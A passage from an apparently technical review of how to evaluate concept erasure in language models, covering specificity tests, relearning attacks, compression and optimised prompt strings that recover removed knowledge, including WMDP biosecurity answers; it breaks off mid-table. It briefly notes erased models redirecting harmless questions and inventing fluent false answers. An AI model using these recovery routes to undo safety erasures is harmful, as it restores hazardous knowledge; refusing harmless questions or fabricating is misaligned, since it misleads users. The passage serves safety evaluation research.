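The concept grade is harder to interpret. For biosecurity, Ashuach and colleagues want the model to forget dangerous details but still discuss infections and medicines, so text that stays on the subject is a good result. When the aim is to erase Harry Potter completely, a high concept grade may mean that the model still knows the books. Llama's concept grade fell from 1.52 before erasure to 1.38 after CRISP. Neither grade measures whether the text is true, so a fluent, false sentence about Hogwarts could get full marks for both. Evaluators who erase whole concepts should report the fluency grade and leave the concept grade out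 of any overall score.

### Putting the concept's words in other contexts

A third kind of test asks whether words associated with the concept still work elsewhere. It matters most for EMBER, which edits the vectors of individual tokens. After Harry Potter is gone, "Harry" should still work in a question about Prince Harry. Suslik and colleagues test this as follows:

1. For each edited token, a Gemini model writes a short message that uses the token without referring to the concept. If no natural sentence fits, it asks what the token means.
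2. Both the original and the erased model reply to the message.
3. The Gemini model compares the two replies and labels the new one. "Consistent" means that it gives essentially the same information. "Semantic shift" means that the information has changed, become generic or disappeared, and this includes refusals and requests for clarification. "Incoherent" means that the reply is broken, empty or too repetitive to mean anything.

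They then compare the labels with a measure of how exclusive each token is to the concept, called TF-IDF:

score = tf × ln(2018 / df)

Here tf is the token's share of all tokens in the concept's Wikipedia article, and df is how many of 2,018 Wikipedia articles contain it. A token that makes up 1% of the concept's article scores 0.046 if it appears in 20 of the 2,018 articles, but only 0.003 if it appears in 1,500 of them.

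Incoherent replies occurred mainly among tokens with high scores. After SNMF and EMBER erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally. When asked to define romance, it described a style of music, which the judge labelled a semantic shift. When asked for a romantic film, it fell into a repetitive loop. After the same two methods erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry.

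Suslik and colleagues conclude that the damage is mostly limited to tokens specific to the concept, noting that EMBER edits at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. But a small share of the vocabulary can include common words. For example, people ask for romantic films without ever mentioning Valentine's Day. When CRISP and EMBER erased Halloween from Gemma, the model answered a question about ghosts by explaining the letter "A". An evaluator can better judge the practical effect of the damage by weighting each token by how often it appears in ordinary text.

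The same pattern appeared after RMU, CRISP and SNMF, none of which edit the token vectors, so EMBER isn't the only cause. When CRISP alone erased gambling from Llama, the model answered a question about the blackjack oak, a kind of tree, with confused repetition about willow oaks. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that one word from an erased field can disrupt an RMU-edited model's answers to unrelated questions.

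The test measures both coherence and specificity. If the model gets stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film, that is a failure of coherence. A fluent but wrong answer about the blackjack oak is a failure of specificity, because the model has lost knowledge outside the erased concept. Evaluators should report the two failure rates separately, because a combined rate would hide which kind of damage the method does.

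Some labels show neither kind of damage. The supposedly neutral messages for Harry Potter include questions about who Voldemort, Hermione and Lupin are. Gemma answered the Hermione question by asking for more context, and the judge labelled this a semantic shift, although successful erasure should produce this kind of reply. Such questions are most likely for tokens with no other common use, and those tokens also have high TF-IDF scores. The test itself therefore creates part of the link between high scores and changed answers. Evaluators can fix this by removing every message that someone ignorant of the concept couldn't answer.

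They should also run the judge on two separately sampled replies from the original model to the same message. If the judge labels many of these pairs as semantic shifts, it is reacting to ordinary variation in wording.

### What a good answer about an erased concept looks like

When someone asks about Harry Potter after the erasure, the model could say that it doesn't know, invent something plausible or change the subject, and none of these scores show which it should do.

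Gandikota and colleagues say that the ideal model behaves as if it had never encountered the concept. But they train smaller models to acknowledge the concept and suggest another topic, though they say developers can change this behaviour. A model that had never encountered the concept would have no basis for treating it as harmful. Their Zephyr model answered a question about a protein in the Epstein-Barr virus by writing "Ew", moving on to computer viruses and ending with a video game. Changing the subject may suit a children's chatbot when someone asks about guns, provided that the chatbot does it briefly and doesn't do it in other conversations. Ashuach and colleagues criticise ELM for redirecting people even when their questions are harmless.

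A model that invents answers can still pass tests of efficacy and fluency. After CRISP erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model answered the question about Lupin by describing the name as a French word for a thief or burglar, though in French a lupin is a flower. The answer is fluent and reveals nothing about the books. It is also arguably how a small model that had never learned about them would respond, since small models often invent answers about unfamiliar things. But users may believe these answers. That does little harm when the question is about a wizard, but a false answer about COVID-19 could lead someone to make a bad medical decision.

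For most purposes, a plain "I don't know" is the best of the three. It doesn't mislead the user, and it is how an honest person who had never heard of the subject would reply. The concept grade and the semantic-shift label can penalise this answer, so evaluators should check that their scoring doesn't. Like a refusal, an "I don't know" doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

The evaluator should choose the preferred kind of answer before testing, because the scores don't show which kind is better. When sorting wrong replies by type for the efficacy test, the evaluator can also count made-up answers and changes of subject. Two models with the same fluency score may differ greatly in how often they mislead people, and these counts show that difference.

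## Testing whether the knowledge returns after retraining (robustness)

To test robustness, the evaluator fine-tunes the erased model on more text about the concept and asks the efficacy questions again. The test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. The main difficulty is that a model can learn about Harry Potter from the retraining text even if none of its old knowledge survived the erasure, so a correct answer is evidence of surviving knowledge only if that text didn't contain the answer.

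Some published tests don't meet this condition. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes each unlearned model on the forget set. This can show whether one model relearns more slowly than another, but even a model that had forgotten everything could learn the answers again from that set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes other variants, in which researchers train on a small part of the forget set or on related text, and update either all the weights or only a small add-on.

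### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing different ones. Their paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, starts from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols:

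I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ stands for the original weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to get the answers back:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
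3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T. This step is called Retraining on T, or RTT.
5. Test the model on V.

The Years dataset pairs major events of the 20th century with their dates. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. So if retraining the model on some of these facts after erasure makes it answer questions about the others correctly, the answers were still in the weights.

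For the second dataset, they sorted MMLU into ten broad categories with little in common, and used four as T, one as V and five as the retain set. The third, WMDP-Deduped, leaves out overlapping WMDP questions, keeping 785 of 3,260. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model. In each test, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

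They tested RMU, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Their main results cover only settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. For the retraining, they tried six learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. They made up to six passes through T and kept the best result on V. They then compared it with the score of the original model after the same training:

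recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT / accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

For knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on web text, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain this, because the model still scored high on Years after retraining even when RMU had been strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25% (chance level).

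They also checked that V can't be inferred from T. They took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and trained it on T, and its best score on V was 31.2%. Random guessing would average 25%, and the best of several dozen tries on 157 questions could easily reach 31% by chance, so T reveals almost nothing about V.

Another experiment tested whether RTT can detect knowledge that is known to remain in the model. The researchers taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

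The independence of the facts is easy to get wrong. An early version of Random Birthdays contained a few duplicate names with different birth years, and retraining recovered the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery rate for two of the three methods fell below 35%, close to what a model that had never learned the birthdays would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, and they recommend testing on the latter. Harry Potter and golf are suitable in this respect because models learn about them in pretraining.

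Training on T can restore V because the unlearning treated both sets alike, so whatever undoes it for one set tends to undo it for the other. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain this in more detail. They analysed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and found that a few directions account for most of the variance. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. From a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k:

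share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × n)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. When retraining has reversed 1% of the change along one direction, it has reversed about 63% of the change along a direction with 100 times the variance. T and V share the high-variance directions, so retraining on T also reverses the change along them for V.

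### Adapting the test to a concept

Facts about a single concept are harder to separate than birthdays. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore retrain on ordinary text about the concept, after removing sentences that might answer the test questions:

1. Collect the concept's Wikipedia article, articles on related concepts, and a long encyclopaedia-style text from GPT-4o.
2. Split everything into sentences.
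3. Convert each sentence and each test answer into a vector, and drop any sentence whose cosine similarity to an answer is 0.34 or more. (A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.)
4. Give each sentence and each test question to a question-answering model, and drop the sentence if the model's confidence that it contains the answer is 0.3 or more.
5. Rejoin the surviving sentences into paragraphs where possible, and read a random 5% of the paragraphs.

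None of the paragraphs they read revealed an answer. But both filters check one sentence at a time, so they can miss an answer spread across two. For example, one sentence might say that Harry's father was James Potter, and another that Harry's middle name is his father's first name.

The hand check is also small, so it could miss a few errors per concept, as could the 5% check of the questions. Five leaked answers would be a tenth of the 50 in the test. An evaluator can catch more leaks by searching the text for every answer and reading each sentence that contains one. Someone who has never read the books can also try to answer the questions from the paragraphs alone.

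Filtering too much causes the opposite error. If only general remarks are left, training on them may not revive knowledge that the model still has, and the erasure will look more robust than it is.

Suslik and colleagues prepared their paragraphs in the same way. They trained all the model's weights for two epochs (passes through the text), then asked the concept questions again in both formats. On Gemma, recovery had levelled off by the second epoch for RMU and CRISP.

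They used a single learning rate (0.00005) for every method, whereas Deeb and Roger searched for the one that recovered the most knowledge. With one fixed setting, a method that only slows down retraining can appear to remove knowledge. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, which aims to make a model harder to fine-tune, and had to try many learning rates and training lengths. With the best of these settings, the RepNoise model did as well as the original model after fine-tuning.

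### Level, gap and recovery rate

Researchers report the outcome of retraining in three ways. The level is the relearned accuracy, which is the erased model's accuracy after retraining. The gap is the relearned accuracy minus the erased model's accuracy before retraining. The recovery rate is the relearned accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

The level is the plainest measure and shows a developer how much someone could get out of the model after training it further. The gap makes methods that erased little look better than they are, although it seems more precise because it appears to isolate what retraining brought back. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for Llama show this. The table gives open-ended accuracy on the erased concepts as a percentage of the baseline, and the gap in percentage points.

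| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 100.8% | 76.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 102.3% | 28.7 |
| ELM | 21.2% | 103.1% | 81.9 |
| RMU | 8.3% | 93.2% | 84.9 |
| PISCES | 7.7% | 65.4% | 57.7 |

AlphaEdit has by far the smallest gap, but it removed only about a quarter of the knowledge, and all of that quarter came back. A method that removed nothing would have an even smaller gap.

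The gap between accuracy before and after retraining can also make an improved method look less robust. On multiple-choice questions, retraining raised Gemma's accuracy from 43.4% to 56% after erasure with RMU, and from 29.9% to 47% after erasure with RMU and EMBER. Adding EMBER widened the gap from about 13 points to 17, even though the retrained model answered fewer questions correctly.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, call the gap the "recovery rate", so readers have to check what a paper means by that term. On Random Birthdays, NPO and their own method, KUnBR, both have a gap of 7.0 points, but after retraining the NPO model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and the KUnBR model 43.9%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap can mean that a method made the model forget little.

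Xiao and colleagues report both level and gap. On Years, their best two combinations of methods ended at 30.9% with a gap of 5.0 and at 33.7% with a gap of 2.0, so the first is better by level and the second by gap. In a close case like this, the level is the better guide to what people can still learn from the model. The gap shows only how far the efficacy score overstated the erasure.

Neither measure separates out what the retraining itself contributes, which can be enough to push scores above 100%, as in the table. An erased model can't have kept more knowledge than the original had, so if it scores higher, the training must have helped in some other way, for example by teaching new facts, giving away answers or making the model better at answering such questions. The original model would probably have gained from the same training too.

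The margins of error for those three scores are 8 to 10 points, so luck could explain the excess over 100%. But Guo and colleagues found the same pattern on Years, where the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 63.2% and the models from four of the six unlearning methods scored between 65.8% and 68.3% after retraining. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that retraining can also add new knowledge, since fine-tuning on the retain set alone may teach a model about a forget set it has never seen.

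The recovery rate deals with this by retraining the original model as a control. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report such a control, but two hypothetical cases show how much it could matter:

- If the same training raised the original Llama to 110% of its baseline, RMU's 93.2% would be a recovery rate of 85%, and PISCES's 65.4% would be 59%.
- If the training damaged the original and lowered it to 80%, PISCES's recovery rate would be 82%, and most of the apparent robustness would be a side effect of poor training.

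For multiple-choice questions, the recovery rate needs a correction for guessing, as the efficacy score does. The corrected version subtracts a floor, f, from both scores:

corrected recovery rate = (retrained erased accuracy − f) / (retrained original accuracy − f)

For questions with four answer options, the floor f can be set at 25%. A better choice is the score of a model that never learned the concept but received the same retraining, because this also subtracts what a model can pick up from the training text. Such a model is available for invented birthdays but rarely for a famous subject. If the floor is 25% and the original model scores 65% after retraining, subtracting the floor from both scores lowers a recovery rate of 88% to about 80%.

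A low score after retraining can also come from damage to the model. On Gemma, MEMIT and PISCES both ended at about 52% of the baseline, but they may not be equally robust. MEMIT had badly harmed the model's general knowledge and writing, so the model may have been unable to relearn the concept or answer questions. To check for such damage, the evaluator can ask the retrained model questions on similar subjects. If it does badly on those too, its low score on the concept is poor evidence of robust erasure.

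### What returned after PISCES and EMBER

The 2025 PISCES paper was the first to compare several methods on this test using whole concepts, such as golf and Harry Potter. After retraining on Llama, PISCES ended at 65.4% of the baseline and the other four methods at 93% to 103%, a difference well beyond the margins of error. On Gemma, PISCES ended at 51.5%, compared with 79% to 85% for RMU, AlphaEdit and ELM.

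Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that directly editing the parameters that encode a concept gives more robust erasure than general fine-tuning. But MEMIT and AlphaEdit also edit MLP weights directly, and in the paper's own table, all the knowledge they erased from Llama returned after retraining. Robustness may therefore depend more on finding the concept's features than on editing the weights directly.

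The average for PISCES hides large differences between concepts. These are some of the results for Gemma, as shares of the baseline:

| Concept | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 10% | 27% |
| Harry Potter | 5% | 32% |
| Ancient Rome | 3% | 41% |
| Republic of Ireland | 11% | 68% |
| Baseball | 14% | 77% |
| Golf | 4% | 77% |

Golf and Harry Potter looked almost equally well erased before retraining, but retraining restored more than three-quarters of the golf score and less than a third of the Harry Potter score. The golf features may have captured less of the model's knowledge. The model may also have learned more from the golf text, since someone who reads several articles about golf can pick up the basic rules even without the sentences that state them. Retraining the original model wouldn't show how much can be learned from the text, because that model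 already answers most of the questions correctly. The evaluator would need to try the text on a model or a person with no knowledge of golf.

Later studies with separate sets of facts confirmed that unlearned knowledge often comes back. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), several methods reduced a 3-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on the forget set to 0%. Training the model on a tenth of that set then raised its accuracy on the rest above 60% in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues used RMU to lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Years from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining returned it to 64.3%. After correction for guessing, that is about 91% of the original knowledge.

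Suslik and colleagues published their results for EMBER in 2026. The table gives raw multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over 18 concepts.

| Method | Gemma, before retraining | Gemma, after retraining | Llama, before retraining | Llama, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 26.9% | 52% |
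| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7% | 44% | 29.1% | 35% |

The original models scored 73.3% (Gemma) and 84.4% (Llama). Measuring efficacy alone isn't enough. The two Llama models in the RMU rows both scored at about chance on the efficacy test before retraining, but afterwards one answered 70% of the questions correctly and the other 47%.

SNMF with EMBER did best on Llama, where it ended at half the level of RMU. On Gemma it had the smallest gap, but CRISP with EMBER ended at a slightly lower level. Suslik and colleagues repeated the experiment on five concepts with five random seeds, which change the starting point of the factorisation and the choice of neutral texts. On Llama, SNMF with EMBER averaged 40.8% after retraining and RMU with EMBER averaged 44.8%, but each varied by more than 3 points between seeds. RMU alone averaged 67.9%, so the benefit of adding EMBER is much clearer than the ranking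 of the methods that include it.

Some of that benefit may come from slower relearning. In Llama, training updates a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text, and rare tokens like "Hogwarts" may not appear often enough in two epochs to repair a large edit. In Gemma, the same vectors also help to predict the next word, so every training step can change them. EMBER's advantage after retraining is indeed smaller on Gemma. Suslik and colleagues checked how recovery levels off on Gemma but not on Llama. Retraining Llama for longer, at several learning rates, would show whether EMBER's advantage there lasts.

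### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared directly

On Llama, PISCES ended at 65% of the baseline after retraining, and SNMF with EMBER ended at 35% raw accuracy. After correction for guessing, 35% raw accuracy is about 17% of the baseline, so SNMF with EMBER's advantage in robustness would be larger on a common scale than the two reported figures suggest.

Even on one scale, the scores aren't directly comparable, because PISCES was tested on written answers and SNMF with EMBER on multiple choice. PISCES suppresses written answers much more than multiple-choice ones, so it would probably do much worse on a multiple-choice test than its 65% suggests. It is also unclear how well a model edited with SNMF and EMBER would write answers after retraining.

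The two papers also cover different numbers of concepts (11 and 18) and use different question formats to choose each method's settings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report their learning rate or number of epochs, so we can't tell whether the training was equally intensive in both papers. RMU, which both papers test, shows the combined effect of these differences. On Llama, it ended at 93% of the baseline in the PISCES paper and at about 76%, after correction for guessing, in the EMBER paper.

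A fair comparison would retrain both edited models and the original on the same text, search the same range of learning rates for each, and test all three with the same questions in both formats.

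## What returned knowledge proves, and which other pressures to test

An erased model may answer questions about Harry Potter again after retraining. This proves that the knowledge was still in its weights only if the answers couldn't have come from anywhere else. Researchers usually conclude that it was still there, but even when the retraining text leaves out the answers, the model might have worked them out from hints or become better at taking the test.

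### When the test teaches the answers

Zhili Feng, Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues make this objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that some evaluations add new information to the model, that results change with the task, and that many scores depend on spurious correlations, which let a model score well without the knowledge in question.

Their first experiment used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it couldn't have known about these authors, yet its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have taken it for returned knowledge.

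The cause of the rise is less clear. Feng and colleagues treat the training and held-out questions as about different people, which is true only if they kept each author's ten questions together. If they instead drew the 500 training questions at random, about 94% of the authors would appear in the training set. Phi-1.5 may also have learned what correct options tend to look like, which would raise its score without teaching it a fact about anyone.

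Prompts can add information too. Earlier researchers had put a string of 100 tokens, optimised by a search program, in front of WMDP's biology questions, and an unlearned model then answered nearly 55% of them correctly. Feng and colleagues compared the information in those answers with the capacity of the string:

answers: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

string: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

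The string is long enough to hold the answers, but its length doesn't prove that it did. The program had worked from fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits.

Feng and colleagues therefore tried to build a string that did add information. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct until it overfitted the test questions, then optimised a string on that model. Putting the string before the questions raised the original Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original had not undergone unlearning, so a rise like this can't by itself be evidence of recovered knowledge. The string may have carried answers, or it may have helped a small model use knowledge it already had. Testing a second string, optimised on a model that hadn't been trained on the test questions, would have distinguished these explanations.

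The task matters as much as the prompt. With an optimised string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as its answer, and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. For retraining, they compared two ways of reading a multiple-choice answer:

by letter: the letter with the highest P(letter | question and options)

by text: the option a with the highest (1/|a|) × log P(a | question)

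Here |a| is the number of tokens in the option. The retrained models tended to recover the original model's accuracy when their answers were read by letter, but recovered less when they were read by text, especially after NPO.

Retraining can also miss knowledge that survived. Feng and colleagues applied unlearning to one model with multiple-choice questions and to another with running text, then retrained each on both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. But retraining can also work when the formats differ. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, and still recovered most of the pretrained facts.

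Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these results. Minimal information injection means a test should add as little information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means it should cover the ways people will use the model. They recommend that researchers state how much information an attack is allowed to add and report what leaks in each format. Because they tried only a few methods and academic benchmarks, their results show that these errors happen but not how often.

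They also cite a result that the objection can hardly explain. Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested an RMU model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. After correction for guessing, that is about 95% of the original's score. Five examples from outside the forget set can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights.

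### Controls that can settle a case

Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrain the model on text with the answers filtered out, which addresses the main objection that the model could relearn the answers from that text. The text also consists of ordinary paragraphs, so the model gets no practice at answering multiple-choice questions.

The model can still infer answers from the text left after filtering. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks who is headmaster when Harry arrives at Hogwarts, and the options are Dumbledore, Snape, Hagrid and Voldemort. The filters look for the correct answer, so they may keep sentences saying that Snape teaches potions, Hagrid is the gamekeeper and Voldemort killed Harry's parents. A model with no prior knowledge of the books could then rule out three options. Open-ended questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. For example, a text that says Ireland's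 parliament and its president's residence are in Dublin suggests that Dublin is the capital without saying so.

Three controls help to separate surviving knowledge from the effects of the test:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Retrain the original model on the same text | Whether the training raises or lowers scores whatever the model has lost |
| Retrain a model that never knew the concept on the same text | How much the text teaches, including by inference |
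| Retrain the erased model on unrelated text of equal length | Whether training of any kind undoes the erasure |

Suppose an erased model answers 10% of the open-ended questions correctly before retraining on text about the concept and 50% after it. The same retraining takes a model that never knew the concept from 2% to 12%, so new learning could explain about 10 of the erased model's 40 points. When the erased model is retrained on unrelated text instead, it reaches 35%. That text can't have taught it anything about the concept, so at least those 25 points came from knowledge that had survived. If unrelated text had not raised the score, the knowledge might still have survived, because some erasures can be reversed only with text about the concept.

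For most famous subjects, nobody has a model that never knew the concept. A practical substitute is to retrain the original model on the filtered text and test it on the questions it first got wrong, which for Gemma are about 24 of the 50 open-ended questions per concept. If it now answers some of them correctly, it learned those answers from the text. These questions are harder than the rest, so the test may understate how much a model can learn from the text.

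A comparison of two methods should account for their models' scores before retraining, which usually differ. Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every epoch of unlearning, retrained all the copies, and compared pairs that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining. Their own technique still led to lower accuracy after retraining, so its advantage didn't come from a different starting point.

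### Facts invented for the test

Invented facts make the controls easy because a model that hasn't trained on them never knew them, but results on invented facts may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining. In Deeb and Roger's correction to their study, once the duplicate names were removed, retraining no longer recovered most of the invented birthdays, except after RMU, but it still recovered facts from pretraining after every unlearning method.

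The retraining would probably have recovered the birthdays if they had still been in the model, since it did recover them when Deeb and Roger deliberately left them in half of the layers. So the two methods had probably removed most of what the model learned in a short round of fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger warn that the test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model, because undoing the change for some facts might not undo it for the others.

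A method can thus pass a robustness test on invented facts and fail the same test on Harry Potter. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) offers a reason by distinguishing the removal of particular texts' influence from the removal of a broader concept, and it places TOFU closer to the first. Removing facts that training added only shallowly may take a small change to the weights, while removing a concept spread through the model may take a wider change.

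Invented facts cause a further problem because the model must first learn them. Fan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning used to set up TOFU and the news part of MUSE, a similar benchmark, substantially reduced a model's ability to follow instructions before any unlearning began. Specificity and coherence scores that use the fine-tuned model as their baseline don't include this damage.

Deeb and Roger saw the difference on only one dataset of invented facts, so nobody knows how large the effect is in general. The effect makes erasure look more robust than it is, while the spurious gains on TOFU make it look less robust. A published TOFU score could contain both errors. Invented facts are better suited to checking that a retraining procedure works than to predicting how well a method will erase a concept such as golf.

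### A network whose knowledge can be read

In a large model, researchers have to infer from behaviour whether knowledge survived. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used a two-layer network small enough to inspect. The network learns to recognise when a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)" is true. Each bracket is a clause and stands in for a concept. After training, the clauses are visible as patterns in the first layer's weights.

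A clause was erased in three ways. Gradient ascent trained the network to fail on it. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original, using only data without the target clause. Each method was tuned until the network never detected the target clause but still recognised the others.

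They then retrained the erased networks on three kinds of data. The table gives the median number of epochs, up to a limit of 60, until a network detected the target clause 80% of the time.

| Erasure method | Target clause only | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never did) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never did) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

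The last column supports the usual inference that the returned knowledge was still in the model. The other clauses shared no variables with the target, so the model couldn't have learned the target from them. Yet the target often came back after gradient ascent and usually came back after the task-vector method. Both methods had left the weights almost unchanged.

The first column shows why a clause's return after retraining doesn't prove that the network had kept it. The distilled network had never trained on the target clause and probably held no trace of it, but it learned the clause in 17 epochs of direct training. A tester who retrained on the forget set would have seen the clause return in all three networks and might have concluded that all three had kept it. Speed gives some indication, since the networks that had kept the clause needed fewer epochs, but a tester with only one network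 would have nothing to compare it with.

Kodama and colleagues also looked at how the clause came back. For each neuron and clause, they took the weight change d made by retraining and measured how much of it lay along the line of the change that erasure had made:

parallel fraction = ‖part of d along that line‖ / ‖d‖

After task-vector erasure and retraining on other clauses, the average fraction of movement along the line was between 0.96 and 1.00. A change in a random direction would average about 0.3 to 0.4, because each comparison involves four to eight weights. The fraction is the same for forward and backward movement, but the network detected the clause again, so retraining had evidently moved the weights back and reversed the erasure.

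These networks had at most eight clauses, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining reverses most of the change in Llama's main activation directions, which suggests that something similar happens in larger models.

### Choosing the other pressures

Retraining on text about the concept is only one way to test an erasure. People also reword questions, ask in other languages, compress models to run on cheaper hardware and fine-tune them for unrelated work. An erasure can withstand one of these and fail under another.

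Fan and colleagues showed this by separating in-domain relearning, which is fine-tuning on the forget set, from out-of-domain fine-tuning on unrelated tasks: solving maths problems, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rating the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the accuracy they measured for Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP questions, where lower accuracy means that less knowledge is available.

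| Condition | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| Then maths problems | 60% | 32% |
| Then sentence pairs | 70% | 35% |
| Then film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Then the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| Then 4-bit compression | 36% | 29% |

RMU resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks well but did not resist fine-tuning on the forget set, whereas NPO failed under both. An evaluator who tried only the unrelated tasks would call RMU robust, and one who tried only the forget set would rank NPO first.

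The NPO result is better evidence of surviving knowledge than RMU's higher figure of 79%, because fine-tuning on sentence pairs doesn't teach biosecurity, while the forget set may contain some of the answers. NPO had damaged the model so badly that it solved none of the maths problems in a separate test. Fine-tuning may therefore have repaired its general ability to answer, but the biosecurity answers could return only if the weights still held them.

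Compression stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group, so rounding may cancel a small edit. On the books part of MUSE, where a higher score means the model retains more knowledge of the text it was trained to forget, 4-bit compression raised the NPO model's score from 2.1 to 30.3. At 8 bits, the score stayed at 2.1. On WMDP, neither level of compression made much difference.

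A lower score on forgotten material after compression can come from general damage to the model rather than better erasure. Compressing the RMU model to 4 bits lowered its score on the forgotten books from 24.4 to 8.2, but the damage also lowered its score on the material it should have kept, from 59.6 to 25.8. Evaluators should therefore repeat the specificity questions after every pressure they apply.

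Testing questions in other languages matters most for methods that depend on particular words. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that EMBER edits English tokens and wouldn't suppress the concept when a prompt uses another language's tokens. PISCES might carry over better to other languages, since one of the features it removed for Greek culture also covered the French word "grecque". An evaluator can check by translating the questions and measuring the original model's baseline in each language. Without that baseline, a poor score in Russian might mean only that the original model already answered those questions poorly.

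Researchers disagree about whether adversarial prompts are worth including. Gandikota and colleagues used them, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dropped them. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to such prompts is more closely correlated with resistance to in-domain relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning, so the relearning test may also give some indication of whether a model is vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

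Which pressures to test depends mainly on who can change the weights:

| Who has access | What they can do | Pressures to test |
|---|---|---|
| Users of a hosted chatbot | Write prompts | Rewording, other formats, other languages, adversarial prompts |
| Customers of a fine-tuning service | Write prompts and supply training text | The same, plus fine-tuning on unrelated text and on text about the concept |
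| The company that runs the model | Compress and update it | Compression and unrelated fine-tuning, then the efficacy questions again on the released version |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Change anything | All of these, with a search over learning rates and training lengths |

A poor relearning score suggests that a model's weights still hold some of the erased knowledge, but users of a hosted chatbot can't directly exploit this if only the company can fine-tune it. The company can avoid some of the other risks by erasing last, as Li and colleagues suggested, and by testing the compressed model that users will reach.

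For open weights, the evaluator also has to consider what information the attacker already has. Deeb and Roger's test assumes an attacker who lacks the removed facts and tries to recover them from the model. An attacker who owns the Harry Potter novels can teach them to any model, however thorough the erasure was. In that case, the useful measure is how much training the erased model needs to learn them compared with a model never trained on the books.

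## Reading the four results together

Low accuracy on questions about the erased concept can have several causes. No single test separates them, so an evaluator has to read the four results side by side.

### Methods that tie on some tests

MEMIT and PISCES scored almost the same on both efficacy and robustness when Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to erase 11 concepts from Gemma. The table gives the two methods' average scores as percentages of the original model's, with 95% margins of error.

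| Test | MEMIT | PISCES |
|---|---|---|
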